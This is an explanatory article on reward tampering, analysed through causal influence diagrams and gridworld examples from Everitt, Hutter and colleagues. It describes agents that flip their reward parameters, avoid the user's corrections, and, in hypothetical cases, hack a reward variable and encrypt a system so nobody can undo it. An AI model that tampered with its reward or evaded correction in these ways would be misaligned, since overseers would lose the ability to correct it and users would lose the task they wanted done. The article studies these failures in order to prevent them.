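# Representing the reward process as causal nodes in influence diagrams

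## Reward processes and causal influence diagrams

Reinforcement learning trains software agents to make sequences of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. In a working system, the reward comes from a sensor, a program that reads the sensor, a person who corrects the program, or often all three, although textbooks usually treat it as a fixed formula. Together these make up the reward process. Because the reward process is part of the same world as the agent, the agent's actions may be able to change it. An agent that can raise its reward this way has an incentive to neglect its task.

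Researchers analyse this problem with causal influence diagrams, graphs whose nodes stand for variables and whose arrows stand for causal effects. They draw each part of the reward process as a node and look for paths through which an action could affect the reward by altering that part. Everitt and Hutter (2019) applied the method to a series of agent designs in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, first released in August 2019. A March 2021 revision, which added Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as authors, redraws several diagrams and renames some concepts, so it matters which version a claim comes from.

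### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step $t$, the environment is in some state $S_t$ and the agent picks an action $A_t$. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, regardless of what happened earlier. A reward function $R(s)$ assigns a number to each state. The agent follows a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Its goal is a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

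Many tasks have this form. In chess, the reward is zero until the end of the game and then −1, 0 or 1. A self-driving car might earn a positive reward for reaching its destination and negative rewards for accidents and traffic offences.

The running example in Everitt and Hutter's paper is much smaller. It is a grid in the style of Sokoban, the puzzle game in which the player pushes crates around a warehouse. The grid holds the agent, three rocks, one diamond and a marked goal area, and the reward at time $t$ is

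$$R_t = (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) - (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step when a diamond is alone in the goal area. If the agent pushes a rock into the area too, the reward drops to 0. In a ten-step episode, a diamond that arrives at step 4 and stays alone yields a total reward of 7, while one that arrives at step 8 yields 3. The best policy is to deliver the diamond quickly and keep the rocks out, which is also what the designer intended.

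### Tampering with the process and gaming it

In this plain gridworld, the reward is a formula that nothing on the grid can change. A robot that sorted real stones would need a camera pointed at the goal area, a program to recognise and count the stones in the image, and probably a person to retrain the program when it misclassified quartz as diamond. All of these are physical, and the robot might be able to reach them. The August 2019 version therefore divides reward tampering into three kinds. The agent may alter the reward function, for example by hacking the program that computes it. It may interfere with the feedback that trains the reward function, by manipulating the user or preventing the user from giving any. Or it may corrupt the input to the reward function, for example by gluing a picture in front of the camera.

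Software offers similar openings. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) cite a 2014 demonstration in which the right sequence of moves makes Super Mario run arbitrary code. An agent playing the game could in principle do this to rewrite its reward function without completing a level.

An agent can also collect undeserved reward without altering the reward process. Suppose the gridworld's programmer swaps the two signs by mistake, so that the agent gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. An agent that then fills the goal area with rocks is exploiting an error in an unaltered reward function, which the literature calls reward gaming. If the formula was right at first and the agent found a way to swap the signs itself, that would be reward tampering, even though the goal area ends up full of rocks in both cases. The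 August 2019 version describes a tampering agent as changing its objective to match reality, whereas an agent normally changes reality to match its objective.

Users can also change the reward process by deliberately correcting the reward function, and parts of the process can break by accident. The August 2019 version distinguishes tampering, correction and accident by what started the change. The March 2021 version adds that an ordinary MDP is not enough to determine whether a behaviour is tampering, because it does not identify any part of the environment as the reward function. Someone has to supply that interpretation, and drawing the parts of the process as separate nodes is one way to do so explicitly.

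### Nodes, arrows and policies

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1970s as a compact alternative to decision trees, which grow exponentially with the number of variables. Howard and Matheson described them in a 1981 paper, Shachter published a method for evaluating them in 1986, and Koller and Milch extended them to several agents in 2003. These diagrams were meant to help people make better decisions, but work on agent incentives uses them to predict what a trained system has reason to do. This work relies on *causal* influence diagrams, in which every arrow between variables in the environment represents a causal effect. Older influence diagrams often required a causal reading only downstream of a decision.

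The diagram is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that each arrow has a direction and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. It contains three types of node. A chance node, drawn as a circle, is a variable determined by nature or some mechanism in the environment. A decision node, drawn as a square, is a choice the agent makes. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, has a real-number value, and the agent aims to maximise the expected sum of the utility nodes.

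Everitt, Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a person's fitness. Calorie intake is the decision node and fitness is the utility node. Physical activity is a chance node with one arrow to fitness and another to step count, as recorded by a fitness tracker. The arrows are causal, so changing a node from outside affects only the nodes downstream of it. For example, shaking the tracker raises the step count but does not change physical activity.

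Arrows into a decision node are information links, drawn dotted to distinguish them from the other arrows. They show what the agent can observe before it chooses. The calorie system has a link from step count but none from physical activity, which it can only infer.

A graph of this kind specifies which variables depend on which. Calculating expected utility also requires a conditional probability distribution $P(X \mid \mathbf{Pa}_X)$ for every chance and utility node $X$, where $\mathbf{Pa}_X$ denotes the parents of $X$, the nodes with arrows into it. For a decision node $A$, the agent supplies the distribution as a policy $\pi(A \mid \mathbf{Pa}_A)$, which can depend only on the nodes with information links into $A$. With the policy added, the model determines the distribution of every variable and therefore the expected utility. Many models can share one graph, and most of what follows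 concerns the graph alone.

### A decision process in three steps

An MDP translates directly into this notation. Picture three states in a row from left to right, with a reward hanging off each state and an action in each of the two gaps:

| Node | Type | Arrows in from | What settles its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ | chance | none | initial distribution $P(S_1)$ |
| $A_1$ | decision | $S_1$ (information link) | the agent's policy |
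| $S_2$ | chance | $S_1$, $A_1$ | $T(S_2 \mid S_1, A_1)$ |
| $A_2$ | decision | $S_2$ (information link) | the agent's policy |
| $S_3$ | chance | $S_2$, $A_2$ | $T(S_3 \mid S_2, A_2)$ |
| $R_1$, $R_2$, $R_3$ | utility | the state of the same step | the reward function $R(S_t)$ |

A third action would affect only a fourth state, which lies outside the diagram. Real episodes run much longer, but Everitt and Hutter chose three steps as a compromise. Three steps are enough to show how an action affects later ones, few enough to read, and repetitive enough that a reader can extend the pattern. Two steps would leave room for only one action, with no later decision for it to affect.

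The table assumes that the agent knows $T$ and $R$, but an agent usually has to learn them. The August 2019 version represents this by adding two chance nodes, a transition parameter $\Theta^{\mathrm{T}}$ with arrows to the later states and a reward parameter $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}$ with arrows to every reward, so that the reward becomes $R(S_t; \Theta^{\mathrm{R}})$. Neither parameter has an information link to an action, which represents the agent's ignorance of their values. Earlier states, actions and rewards all provide evidence about these hidden parameters, so the current state is no longer enough to choose well, and $A_2$ needs information links from the whole history.

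Everitt and Hutter usually use one diagram to describe both reality and the agent's beliefs about it. They therefore assume that the agent understands the general structure of its situation, though not every detail, since some parameters are hidden from it. They argue that a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually work out most of what is relevant, whether or not its designers want it to. For the same reason, they analyse incentives. Training data, algorithms and random seeds all shape what a present-day agent does, and incentives indicate the direction its behaviour tends to take as it becomes more capable.

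### The path test

Causes act forward along arrows. An action can therefore change only nodes downstream of it, and a change to a node can affect the agent's utility only if some utility node lies downstream of that node. Together these facts yield a test. A variable $X$ can carry an instrumental control incentive, meaning that the agent can gain utility by influencing it, only if $X$ lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility node:

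$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U,$$

where a dashed arrow stands for a chain of arrows that all point the same way.

In the three-step diagram, $S_2$ meets the criterion because two paths from the first action run through it. One goes straight on to the second reward, and the other reaches the third reward by way of $S_3$. In the gridworld, these paths represent a push that puts the diamond in the goal area now or later, and the designer is happy with both. $S_1$ fails because no action comes before it. The reward parameter $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}$ also fails. It has arrows to every reward, so a different value might greatly increase the agent's reward, but no arrow enters it, so the agent cannot change it. The incentive to tamper appears only in diagrams where an action has a path to the reward parameter.

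The name "instrumental control incentive" comes from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. The August 2019 tampering paper uses "tampering incentive" for nearly the same thing, and the March 2021 version uses "instrumental goal". Before these papers, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues used a broader notion, the intervention incentive, which an agent has on $X$ if it would gain from being able to set $X$ at will, whether or not it actually can. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that this overstates what shapes an agent's choices. In their example, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it could not bring that about. Their definition requires a path from the decision to $X$, a refinement that the August 2019 tampering paper had already made informally.

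*Agent Incentives* gives the exact definition for a diagram with one decision $D$. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$, in a situation where the agent has observed $\mathbf{pa}_D$, if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}_D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathbf{pa}_D\,].$$

Here $U$ is total utility, $X_d$ is the value $X$ would take if the decision were $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ took that value while everything else responded to the decision actually made. The agent can be thought of as having two copies of its decision, one that acts only through $X$ and one that acts through every other path. The incentive exists if changing the first copy can change utility.

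### What a missing path proves

The test is much stronger in one direction than in the other, and the proof in *Agent Incentives* shows why. If no directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node, then either no path leads from $D$ to $X$ or none leads from $X$ to a utility node $U$. In the first case, changing the decision doesn't change $X$, so $X_d = X$. In the second, changing $X$ doesn't change the utility. Either way, the two expectations above are equal. The argument doesn't depend on any probabilities or reward values, so it holds for every model with the same graph.

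Proving the other direction requires only one model in which the incentive exists. Suppose the decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything off the path is zero. The utility then equals the decision, so the optimal choice is 1, with utility 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have had under a choice of 0, the utility would fall to 0. So the graph is compatible with an incentive on $X$.

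Other models with the same graph may have no such incentive. If every state of the gridworld has the same reward, the diagram still contains the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, but the agent gains nothing by moving anything.

A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible, and Carey (2024), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, lists what this leaves open. Nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows one, although Carey suggests that an argument from measure theory might settle the question. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. A missing path does rule out an incentive, but only if the graph omits no real causal influences.

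### Influence for the sake of information

Some variables that pass the path test affect utility only by changing what the agent later knows. In the fitness tracker example, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues ask which nodes, besides calorie intake, the system would benefit from controlling. Physical activity is one, since more activity improves fitness. The tracker's firmware is another, but updating it helps only by making the step count more accurate, which allows a better recommendation. They say that activity offers an incentive for direct control and the firmware an incentive for information. A variable can offer both if it reaches the utility by several paths.

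The August 2019 tampering paper turns this into a rule for sequences of actions. If every path from $X$ to a utility node passes through at least one of the agent's own actions, the only reason to influence $X$ is to learn more about something upstream of it. Add to the three-step diagram a camera image that $A_1$ can affect and $A_2$ observes, and that has no arrow to any state or reward. It lies on the path

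$$A_1 \to \text{image} \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3,$$

so it passes the path test. Yet the agent has nothing to gain by faking the image. It will choose $A_2$ itself, with the same rewards in view, and a false picture could only lead it to a worse choice or to one it could have made anyway. Wiping the lens is another matter. Had there been a second arrow from the image straight to $R_3$, because the reward function read the same camera, a fake could have paid off.

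The condition concerns the agent's own actions. If a path runs through someone else's decision, such as the user's, the agent may still be able to steer that person, and the rule does not protect against this. Everitt and Hutter make this distinction in their August 2019 definition of a tampering incentive as an incentive for control that the agent can act on. The definition excludes incentives for better information.

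Before looking for paths, the analyst can also cut irrelevant information links, which removes some paths altogether. An information link is irrelevant if the observation can add nothing to what the agent already has. Suppose the calorie system also sees an estimate of walking distance that a program computes from the step count alone. The estimate adds no information about physical activity beyond the step count, so its link is irrelevant. The analyst can identify such links using d-separation, a standard graphical criterion that determines whether one variable can carry information about another once certain others are known.

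### One decision and several

The if-and-only-if result in *Agent Incentives* covers diagrams with exactly one decision, but tampering diagrams have at least two. *Agent Incentives* mentions two ways to reduce the problem to one decision, and *Incentives from a causal perspective*, a post by Everitt, Fox and colleagues from the Causal Incentives Working Group, discusses the drawbacks of each. The first is to treat the entire policy as a single decision made at the start. This works for a single agent, but it doesn't show which action an incentive belongs to. The second is to fix the policies for all decisions but one and study the remaining decision, which is awkward because real policies adapt when circumstances change.

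Carey's thesis supplies most of the missing step. With several decisions, whether an incentive exists at one of them can depend on what the agent does at the others. Carey's example is a lock with two dials, set in sequence, that opens on 9–9. If the first dial is set to 9, the second dial's setting determines whether the lock opens and therefore carries an instrumental control incentive. If the first dial is set to 8, the lock stays shut regardless of the second, so the incentive is absent. Carey therefore distinguishes four senses in which a multi-decision diagram can have an incentive at a given decision: under all policies for the other decisions, under all optimal ones, under at least one optimal one, or under at least one policy. The last sense is the weakest, and each of the others implies it.

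The weakest sense is also easy to test. An incentive exists under some policy for the other decisions exactly when it could exist with those decisions replaced by chance nodes, since a chance node can behave in any way a policy can. So the analyst converts every decision but one into a chance node and applies the single-decision test. If no path runs from the remaining decision through $X$ to a utility node, there is no instrumental control incentive on $X$ in any of the four senses. The half of the test that rules out incentives therefore also applies to tampering diagrams.

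The other half has no such general proof. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) addressed the related question of which observations are worth having. It gave the first complete graphical criterion for diagrams with several decisions, but left instrumental control incentives to future work. The missing proof matters little in practice, because a path only indicates that an incentive is possible.

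The rule about information has weaker support. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues derived the distinction between control and information for diagrams with one decision, and announced a second part of their paper for several. But the case that matters for tampering is an early action that alters what a later action observes, which cannot arise with only one decision. Carey's result does not help either, because it turns the later action into a chance node and then counts a path through it like any other. In tampering diagrams, the rule rests on the informal argument that an agent gains nothing by misleading itself.

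That argument holds only if the earlier and later actions serve the same objective, and they don't always. The March 2021 version models some agents whose reward function changes during the episode as a series of agents, one per action, each maximising its own rewards. An early agent may then have an incentive to mislead a later one. Carey leaves diagrams with several agents to future work and cautions that when agents respond strategically to one another's policies, incentives might arise along paths that the original graph does not show.

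## The reward function as a variable that actions can change

A single reward parameter $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}$ with no incoming arrows suits a board game, where no legal move changes the scoring, but not a robot whose reward comes from a program on a computer in the next room. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) observe in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume a secure reward function, so they can perform poorly when the agent can tamper with whatever generates the reward. To represent an insecure reward function, Everitt and Hutter replace the single parameter with one for each time step, $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_1, \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2, \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_3$, and let actions affect the later ones.

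### One parameter per time step

The reward at time $t$ is now

$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t).$$

The $R$ on the right is the reward functional, a fixed rule that takes a state and a parameter and returns a number. Filling in the parameter gives a reward function, $R(\cdot\,; \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t)$, which needs only a state. If software computes the reward, one can think of the parameter as the program's text, which can change, and the functional as the fixed machine that runs it. Everitt and Hutter often call the parameter itself "the reward function", since the functional is always clear from the context. The name "implemented reward function" for $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t$ follows the same convention.

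In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld the parameter is a pair of numbers, one for each kind of stone:

$$R_t = \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

Setting the diamond parameter to 1 and the rock parameter to −1 recovers the original formula. Each parameter can only be 1 or −1, so the gridworld has four possible reward functions. Reward is highest when both parameters are 1, because rocks then add to it as diamonds do.

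Each $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t$ is a chance node with arrows from the previous step's parameter, because a program normally stays the same, and from the previous step's action, because the agent may have changed the parameter.

Slightly before the tampering paper, Everitt and Hutter (2018) drew the reward function as a series of nodes in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. They used an ordinary causal graph and followed the rule that every causal relationship the agent can influence should have its own node, while one that nobody can alter needs only an arrow. In their graph, a human writes the first reward function but doesn't change it again, so any later changes come from the agent or other events.

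### The intended reward function and the update

The March 2021 version of the tampering paper gives the human a continuing part. It adds a node $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*$, the intended reward function, which would encourage the task the user actually wants done. The August 2019 version has the same parameter, under the name "user reward parameter", but uses it only when it turns to user feedback. With $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*$ in the diagram, every state has two rewards:

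$$\text{observed: } R(S_t; \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t) \qquad\qquad \text{intended: } R(S_t; \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*).$$

A standard agent maximises the sum of the observed rewards, while the user wants the intended ones to be high.

The node $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*$ represents a fact about the user, and it belongs in the diagram because that fact affects the corrections the user makes. Nobody has to be able to write it down. The 2018 report gives several reasons why a designer could not: people do not fully know their own preferences, they cannot put everything they do know into a program, and the program has access only to the agent's actions and observations, not to the state of the world.

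The implemented function then changes from step to step according to an update distribution,

$$P(\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_{t+1} \mid \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t, \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*, S_t, A_t).$$

If nothing happens, the new parameter equals the old one. If the user makes a correction, the new parameter depends on what the user wants, hence $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*$. The state and the action appear because they help determine whether a correction takes place, and also because the agent may do the rewriting itself. A single distribution thus covers user corrections and agent influence, and no term in it marks one change as legitimate and another as tampering. (The diagram also omits some arrows, such as one from the reward parameter to the next state. Several later conclusions depend on those omissions.)

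### The two kinds of path

The first action can now reach the second reward in two ways:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2 \to R_2.$$

On the left, the agent pushes a diamond into the goal area, which changes the input to the reward function. On the right, the agent leaves the stones where they are and changes how much reward they give. Both routes lead to the third reward, the first through $S_2 \to S_3$ and the second through $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_3$. By the path test, the agent can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$, which it could not have on the fixed parameter.

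The path test treats these routes alike. Everitt and Hutter welcome one and not the other because the user gets utility from the states, and rarely from the reward parameters directly. However, a path that passes through a state can still be unwelcome. Because the update depends on $S_t$, the diagram also contains $A_1 \to S_2 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_3 \to R_3$. An agent that uses its first action to move out of the user's reach affects its reward along this path, because it misses a correction it would otherwise have received.

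Like any path in an influence diagram, this one shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, the March 2021 version notes that an agent whose implemented reward function already gives every state the maximum reward would gain nothing by changing that function.

### Fetch or flip

In a small example constructed to illustrate the two paths, the goal area holds 3 rocks and no diamonds. The reward function initially gives +1 per diamond and −1 per rock, as the user intends. The agent has two actions to choose. "Fetch" adds a diamond to the goal area, and "flip" sets the rock parameter to +1. The table omits the first reward because it is −3 whatever the agent does.

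| Plan | Observed $R_2$, $R_3$ | Observed total | Intended $R_2$, $R_3$ | Intended total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fetch, fetch | −2, −1 | −3 | −2, −1 | −3 |
| fetch, flip | −2, 4 | 2 | −2, −2 | −4 |
| flip, fetch | 3, 4 | 7 | −3, −2 | −5 |
| flip, flip | 3, 3 | 6 | −3, −3 | −6 |

A standard agent flips and then fetches. The flip turns three liabilities into assets at once, and the diamond it fetches afterwards still counts. This plan's total observed reward is 7, but its total intended reward is −5. Fetching twice is the best plan for the user but has the lowest observed reward.

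The exact definition of an instrumental control incentive shows that the gain comes from the reward parameter. If the second action is fixed at "fetch", only the first decision remains, and the best choice is "flip", with a total reward of 7. If $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$ instead took the value it would have had if the agent had fetched first, while the stones stayed where the flip left them, the rewards would be −3 and −2, for a total of −5. The definition requires only that these two totals differ.

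If the goal area starts with no rocks, the incentive disappears, although the diagram is the same in both cases. Fetching twice earns 1 and 2, while flipping and then fetching earns 0 and 1, because there are no rocks to count when the parameter is flipped.

In this example the flip does not damage the stones. The user loses only the diamond the agent could have been fetching meanwhile. An agent that could also push in more rocks would do active harm, since each extra rock would now earn it reward.

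### The gridworld before and after the user

Both versions of the tampering paper build the reward parameters into the gridworld as tiles that the agent can walk over, and standing on a tile switches its parameter between 1 and −1. In the August 2019 version the parameters start out right, so the agent has a good reward function and can spoil it. In the March 2021 version they start out wrong. Rocks count +1 and diamonds −1, the error that the careless programmer made in the earlier example of reward gaming, but the map now has a user tile, and a visit there sets both parameters to their intended values. For the rock parameter, the update in the 2021 gridworld is

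$$\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_{\text{rock},\,t+1} = \begin{cases} \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_{*\text{rock}} & \text{if the agent visits the user tile} \\ -\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_{\text{rock},\,t} & \text{if the agent stands on the rock-parameter tile} \\ \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_{\text{rock},\,t} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The diamond parameter has the same rule with its own tile. Without the first line, these are the mechanics of the 2019 gridworld.

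Because of that first line, the agent can misbehave by avoiding correction, which is impossible in the older gridworld. The agent starts with a wall on one side and the user directly below it, and the shortest way to the stones leads over the user tile. The map holds one diamond and two rocks. The corrected reward function gives at most 1 per step, for the diamond alone, while the uncorrected one gives up to 2, for the rocks. The agent therefore gets more reward by walking around the user, even if it never touches a parameter tile. It gets still more by also switching the diamond parameter, and according to Everitt and Hutter, an optimal standard agent ends up with both parameters at 1 and collects both kinds of stone.

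Adding the user to the diagram also shows how reward gaming and reward tampering can both start from a mistake in the reward function. An agent that gathers rocks because it has not yet met the user is gaming the reward by exploiting the mistake. If it deliberately acts to preserve the mistake, it is tampering, because it interferes with the process that would have corrected the function. The August 2019 description of tampering as changing the objective to match reality does not fit the second agent well, because its objective never changes.

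In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a post about the 2019 paper, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a third gridworld, where the agent can change the reward function by pushing words around. They borrow the idea from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which the player can move the words that state the rules. The agent is initially rewarded for collecting diamonds, but the grid has more rocks, so it can get the most reward by first pushing the reward word so that rocks count and then collecting rocks. In their experiments, a standard agent quickly learned to do this. It collected more reward than an agent designed to judge its plans by the reward function in place when it plans, but was much worse at collecting diamonds.

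They argue that such a toy captures tampering in general, because wherever tampering is possible, the agent can do something in its environment that changes the implemented reward function and so the rewards that follow. Examples are hacking into the computer that holds the function and, in the toy, pushing a word. This is a good argument about the structure of the problem, but not about how hard tampering is, since pushing a word takes no more skill than pushing a stone. The same post describes this type of hacking as beyond the reinforcement learning agents of the day in most environments.

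An agent can learn to change its reward function without understanding what it is changing. The August 2019 version considers an agent that learns to predict its rewards from the reward signal it has observed. If the agent walks over the parameter tiles a few times, a good predictive model will predict that rewards change afterwards, and the agent will begin to prefer plans that cross those tiles.

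### Cases outside the gridworld

Most of the cases in this literature are hypothetical, and the 2018 report contains the most detailed one. An automated system administrator monitors a company's computers, blocks attacks and installs patches. Its carefully designed reward function considers both the performance and the integrity of the system. While examining a suspicious process, it notices that a variable in memory correlates almost perfectly with its own reward. It finds that it can raise its reward far beyond the normal range by changing the variable. It then starts to encrypt the whole system with a secret key, so that nothing can lower the variable again. The encryption is comparable to walking around the user tile, because in both cases the agent gains a favourable reward process and then prevents others from correcting it.

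In another hypothetical case, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. This is a more extreme version of the flip. Every state now earns the maximum, so the agent has no further reason to do anything for its user.

The report also describes a self-improving system that accidentally damages its reward function. The damage would follow the same arrow from action to reward parameter, but the system would have no incentive to cause it. The path test identifies what an agent has an incentive to do, so a designer worried about accidents has to check separately which of these arrows an agent might act through unintentionally.

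The real cases come from biology. Olds and Milner reported in 1954 that rats would stimulate their own brains through an implanted electrode, and doctors have since seen similar behaviour in people with implanted electrodes. The word "wireheading" comes from this practice. The 2018 report adds hedonic drugs, which also produce pleasure without the events that normally cause it. These cases show that a learning system can come to prefer its reward to the things the reward was supposed to track. They are only analogies, because nobody designed a rat's reward function for an intended task.

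The 2018 report classifies the system administrator and the rats as cases of reward *signal* corruption, which its graph represents with a separate arrow directly from the action to the reward. A change to the signal affects one step, whereas a change to the reward function may last. The later influence diagrams don't have this direct arrow, so they must represent an agent that overwrites the reward variable as one that changes the function computing it. The distinction between the two cases therefore depends on which arrows the diagram includes.

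### Why a plain decision process does not reveal tampering

The diagram with a changeable reward function is, mathematically, still an ordinary MDP. Treat the pair $(S_t, \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t)$ as one large state. The reward is then a fixed function of that state, and an action that alters $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t$ is simply a move from one state to another. In the constructed example the large state consists of the number of diamonds $d$, the number of rocks $r$ and a sign $\sigma$, and the reward is always

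$$d + \sigma r.$$

"Flip" changes $\sigma$ from −1 to +1. The same numbers could describe a quarry that pays to have its rocks taken away until it finds a customer, after which each rock brings in money. "Flip" would then mean finding the customer, and a manager would want the agent to do that first. The two cases have the same states, transitions, rewards and optimal policy, but only the first involves tampering.

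Hence the requirement in the March 2021 version that someone first label part of the environment as the implemented reward function.

That label alone does not determine whether an influence on the reward function counts as tampering, because the agent's actions may change the function in ways the user wants. In the gridworld, stepping on the user tile changes the parameters, and so does stepping on a parameter tile. To tell which influences are tampering, the 2021 version also needs the "intended-RF conditions" (RF stands for reward function), under which the user expects the implemented function to become the intended one. Formally, these conditions are a subset of all state-action pairs. The two conditions in the gridworld are that the agent does not walk around the user and that it does not visit the parameter tiles.

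An agent can break both conditions and still get a good result. Suppose it avoids the user and steps once on each parameter tile. This switches both wrong signs and gives the agent exactly the reward function the user intended. The agent has still broken both conditions. The user had no reason to expect a good outcome from that route, and an agent free to set its own parameters could just as easily have stopped after the first tile.

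The conditions are easy to confuse with the intended reward function. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey that reproduces the 2021 model and its gridworld, attributes the bans on avoiding the user and visiting the tiles to that function. But the function only counts stones, so a diamond in the goal area earns the same reward whichever way the agent walked, and the function cannot rule out a route.

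### Whether the labels are arbitrary

If people have to supply the labels, they might seem able to make any behaviour count as tampering by changing which variables they label as reward parameters. The algebra allows this. In $d + \sigma r$, one could label the number of diamonds $d$ as the reward parameter and the sign $\sigma$ as part of the state. Fetching a diamond would then count as changing the reward function, and flipping the sign would count as ordinary work.

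*Defining AI wireheading*, a forum post, accepts part of this. It defines wireheading as taking control of a measuring system instead of optimising the property the system measures, and concludes that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder". If people really want the measurement itself, for example because their AI is competing for the highest score in a game, controlling it is not a failure.

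A verdict can depend on someone's purpose without being arbitrary. Whether something counts as a lock also depends on what somebody wants to keep out. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, introducing drafts of two papers on tampering, object to the reply "but the agent maximized its given reward function", which they say typically assumes the wrong framing. The reply has some force against complaints of reward gaming, where one function stays in place throughout. The tampering diagram distinguishes the function the designer installed, the one now running and the one the user intended, so there is no single given function, and the agent helped cause the difference between them.

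The designer's purpose also explains why diamonds make a poor reward parameter. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and cares about the sign only as a means of getting them.

Everitt and Hutter have a further defence, which does not depend on what anyone wants. They argue that in practice the implemented reward function is a recognisable object. The August 2019 version describes it as typically a computer program on a nearby computer, which a designer can easily hand over, whereas the relation between the world and the agent's observations is complex and mostly outside the designer's control. In the 2021 version, an implemented reward function takes a concrete string of bits as its input, and one can query it on any input. A pile of diamonds fails this test because no one can feed it a description of a hypothetical state and read off a reward.

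This works well for a program in a known file but less well when a person decides the reward, because people get tired, change their minds and cannot be run on a million hypothetical inputs. The 2021 version also assumes that an implemented reward function exists at every step and always gives well-defined outputs, so it does not cover an agent that smashes the computer.

A designer can list the forbidden tiles in a gridworld, but there is no comparable list for the automated system administrator's intended-RF conditions. The administrator installs patches as part of its job, and one of them might be the manufacturer's correction to the administrator's reward function. The user wants it to install that patch, but installing a forged one is tampering, even though the keystrokes could be the same. To distinguish the two cases, the conditions would have to refer to where the patch came from,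 so the state in the diagram would have to record its origin.

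## Arrows left out and the time index on the reward function

To leave an arrow out of a causal influence diagram is to assume that one variable has no direct effect on another. Any claim that an agent has no incentive to tamper rests on such assumptions. The March 2021 version of the tampering paper explicitly assumes that the reward function is private, that it is uninformative about state transitions, and that rewards are state-based.

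### Three missing arrows

A private reward function affects later states only through the agent's own actions, so the diagram has no arrow from $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_t$ to $S_{t+1}$. Restoring the arrow creates the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

The agent may then gain by changing its reward function even if the change doesn't affect how it scores anything. The 2021 version gives the example of an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The August 2019 version made the same point with open-source game theory, which studies players that can read one another's programs and where a player may need to change its own reward function to secure a good contract. The assumption holds exactly in the gridworld, since stones do not react to parameters. Everitt and Hutter expect it to hold at least approximately in their other examples.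 The automated system administrator is a doubtful case, because the program that computes its reward runs on one of the machines it manages.

The 2021 version states the "uninformative" assumption in two ways that do not match. The arrow it prints as absent runs from the intended reward function $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*$ to the state $S_t$, but its probability statement conditions on the implemented functions $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_{1:t}$, meaning all those in force up to time $t$. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, the requirement on the implemented functions amounts to

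$$P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t, \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_{1:t}) = P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t).$$

Removing the arrow from $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*$ does not guarantee this, because other people might still read the implemented function and react to it. If the function is also private, the equation follows.

Restoring the arrow from $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_*$ gives the agent nothing new to control, since no action can change what the user intends. It does give the agent something to learn. Suppose a user who dislikes rocks tends to carry them out of the goal area by hand. What the user wants then affects both the corrections and the stones:

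$$\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2 \leftarrow \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_* \to S_3.$$

An agent that sees the user correct the rock parameter can predict that some rocks will soon disappear. It may therefore seek corrections as clues about the world, whether or not it has any use for them as corrections.

Rewards are state-based if the reward function scores only the state, which here excludes the reward parameters. Counting stones is state-based, and so is a penalty for standing on a parameter tile, because the agent's position is part of the state. A penalty of ten points whenever the rock parameter differs from its starting value is not state-based, because it makes the score that the first reward function gives to the second state depend on $\Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2$. The path $A_1 \to \Theta^{\mathrm{R}}_2 \to R_2$ then exists even for an agent that always uses its first reward function.

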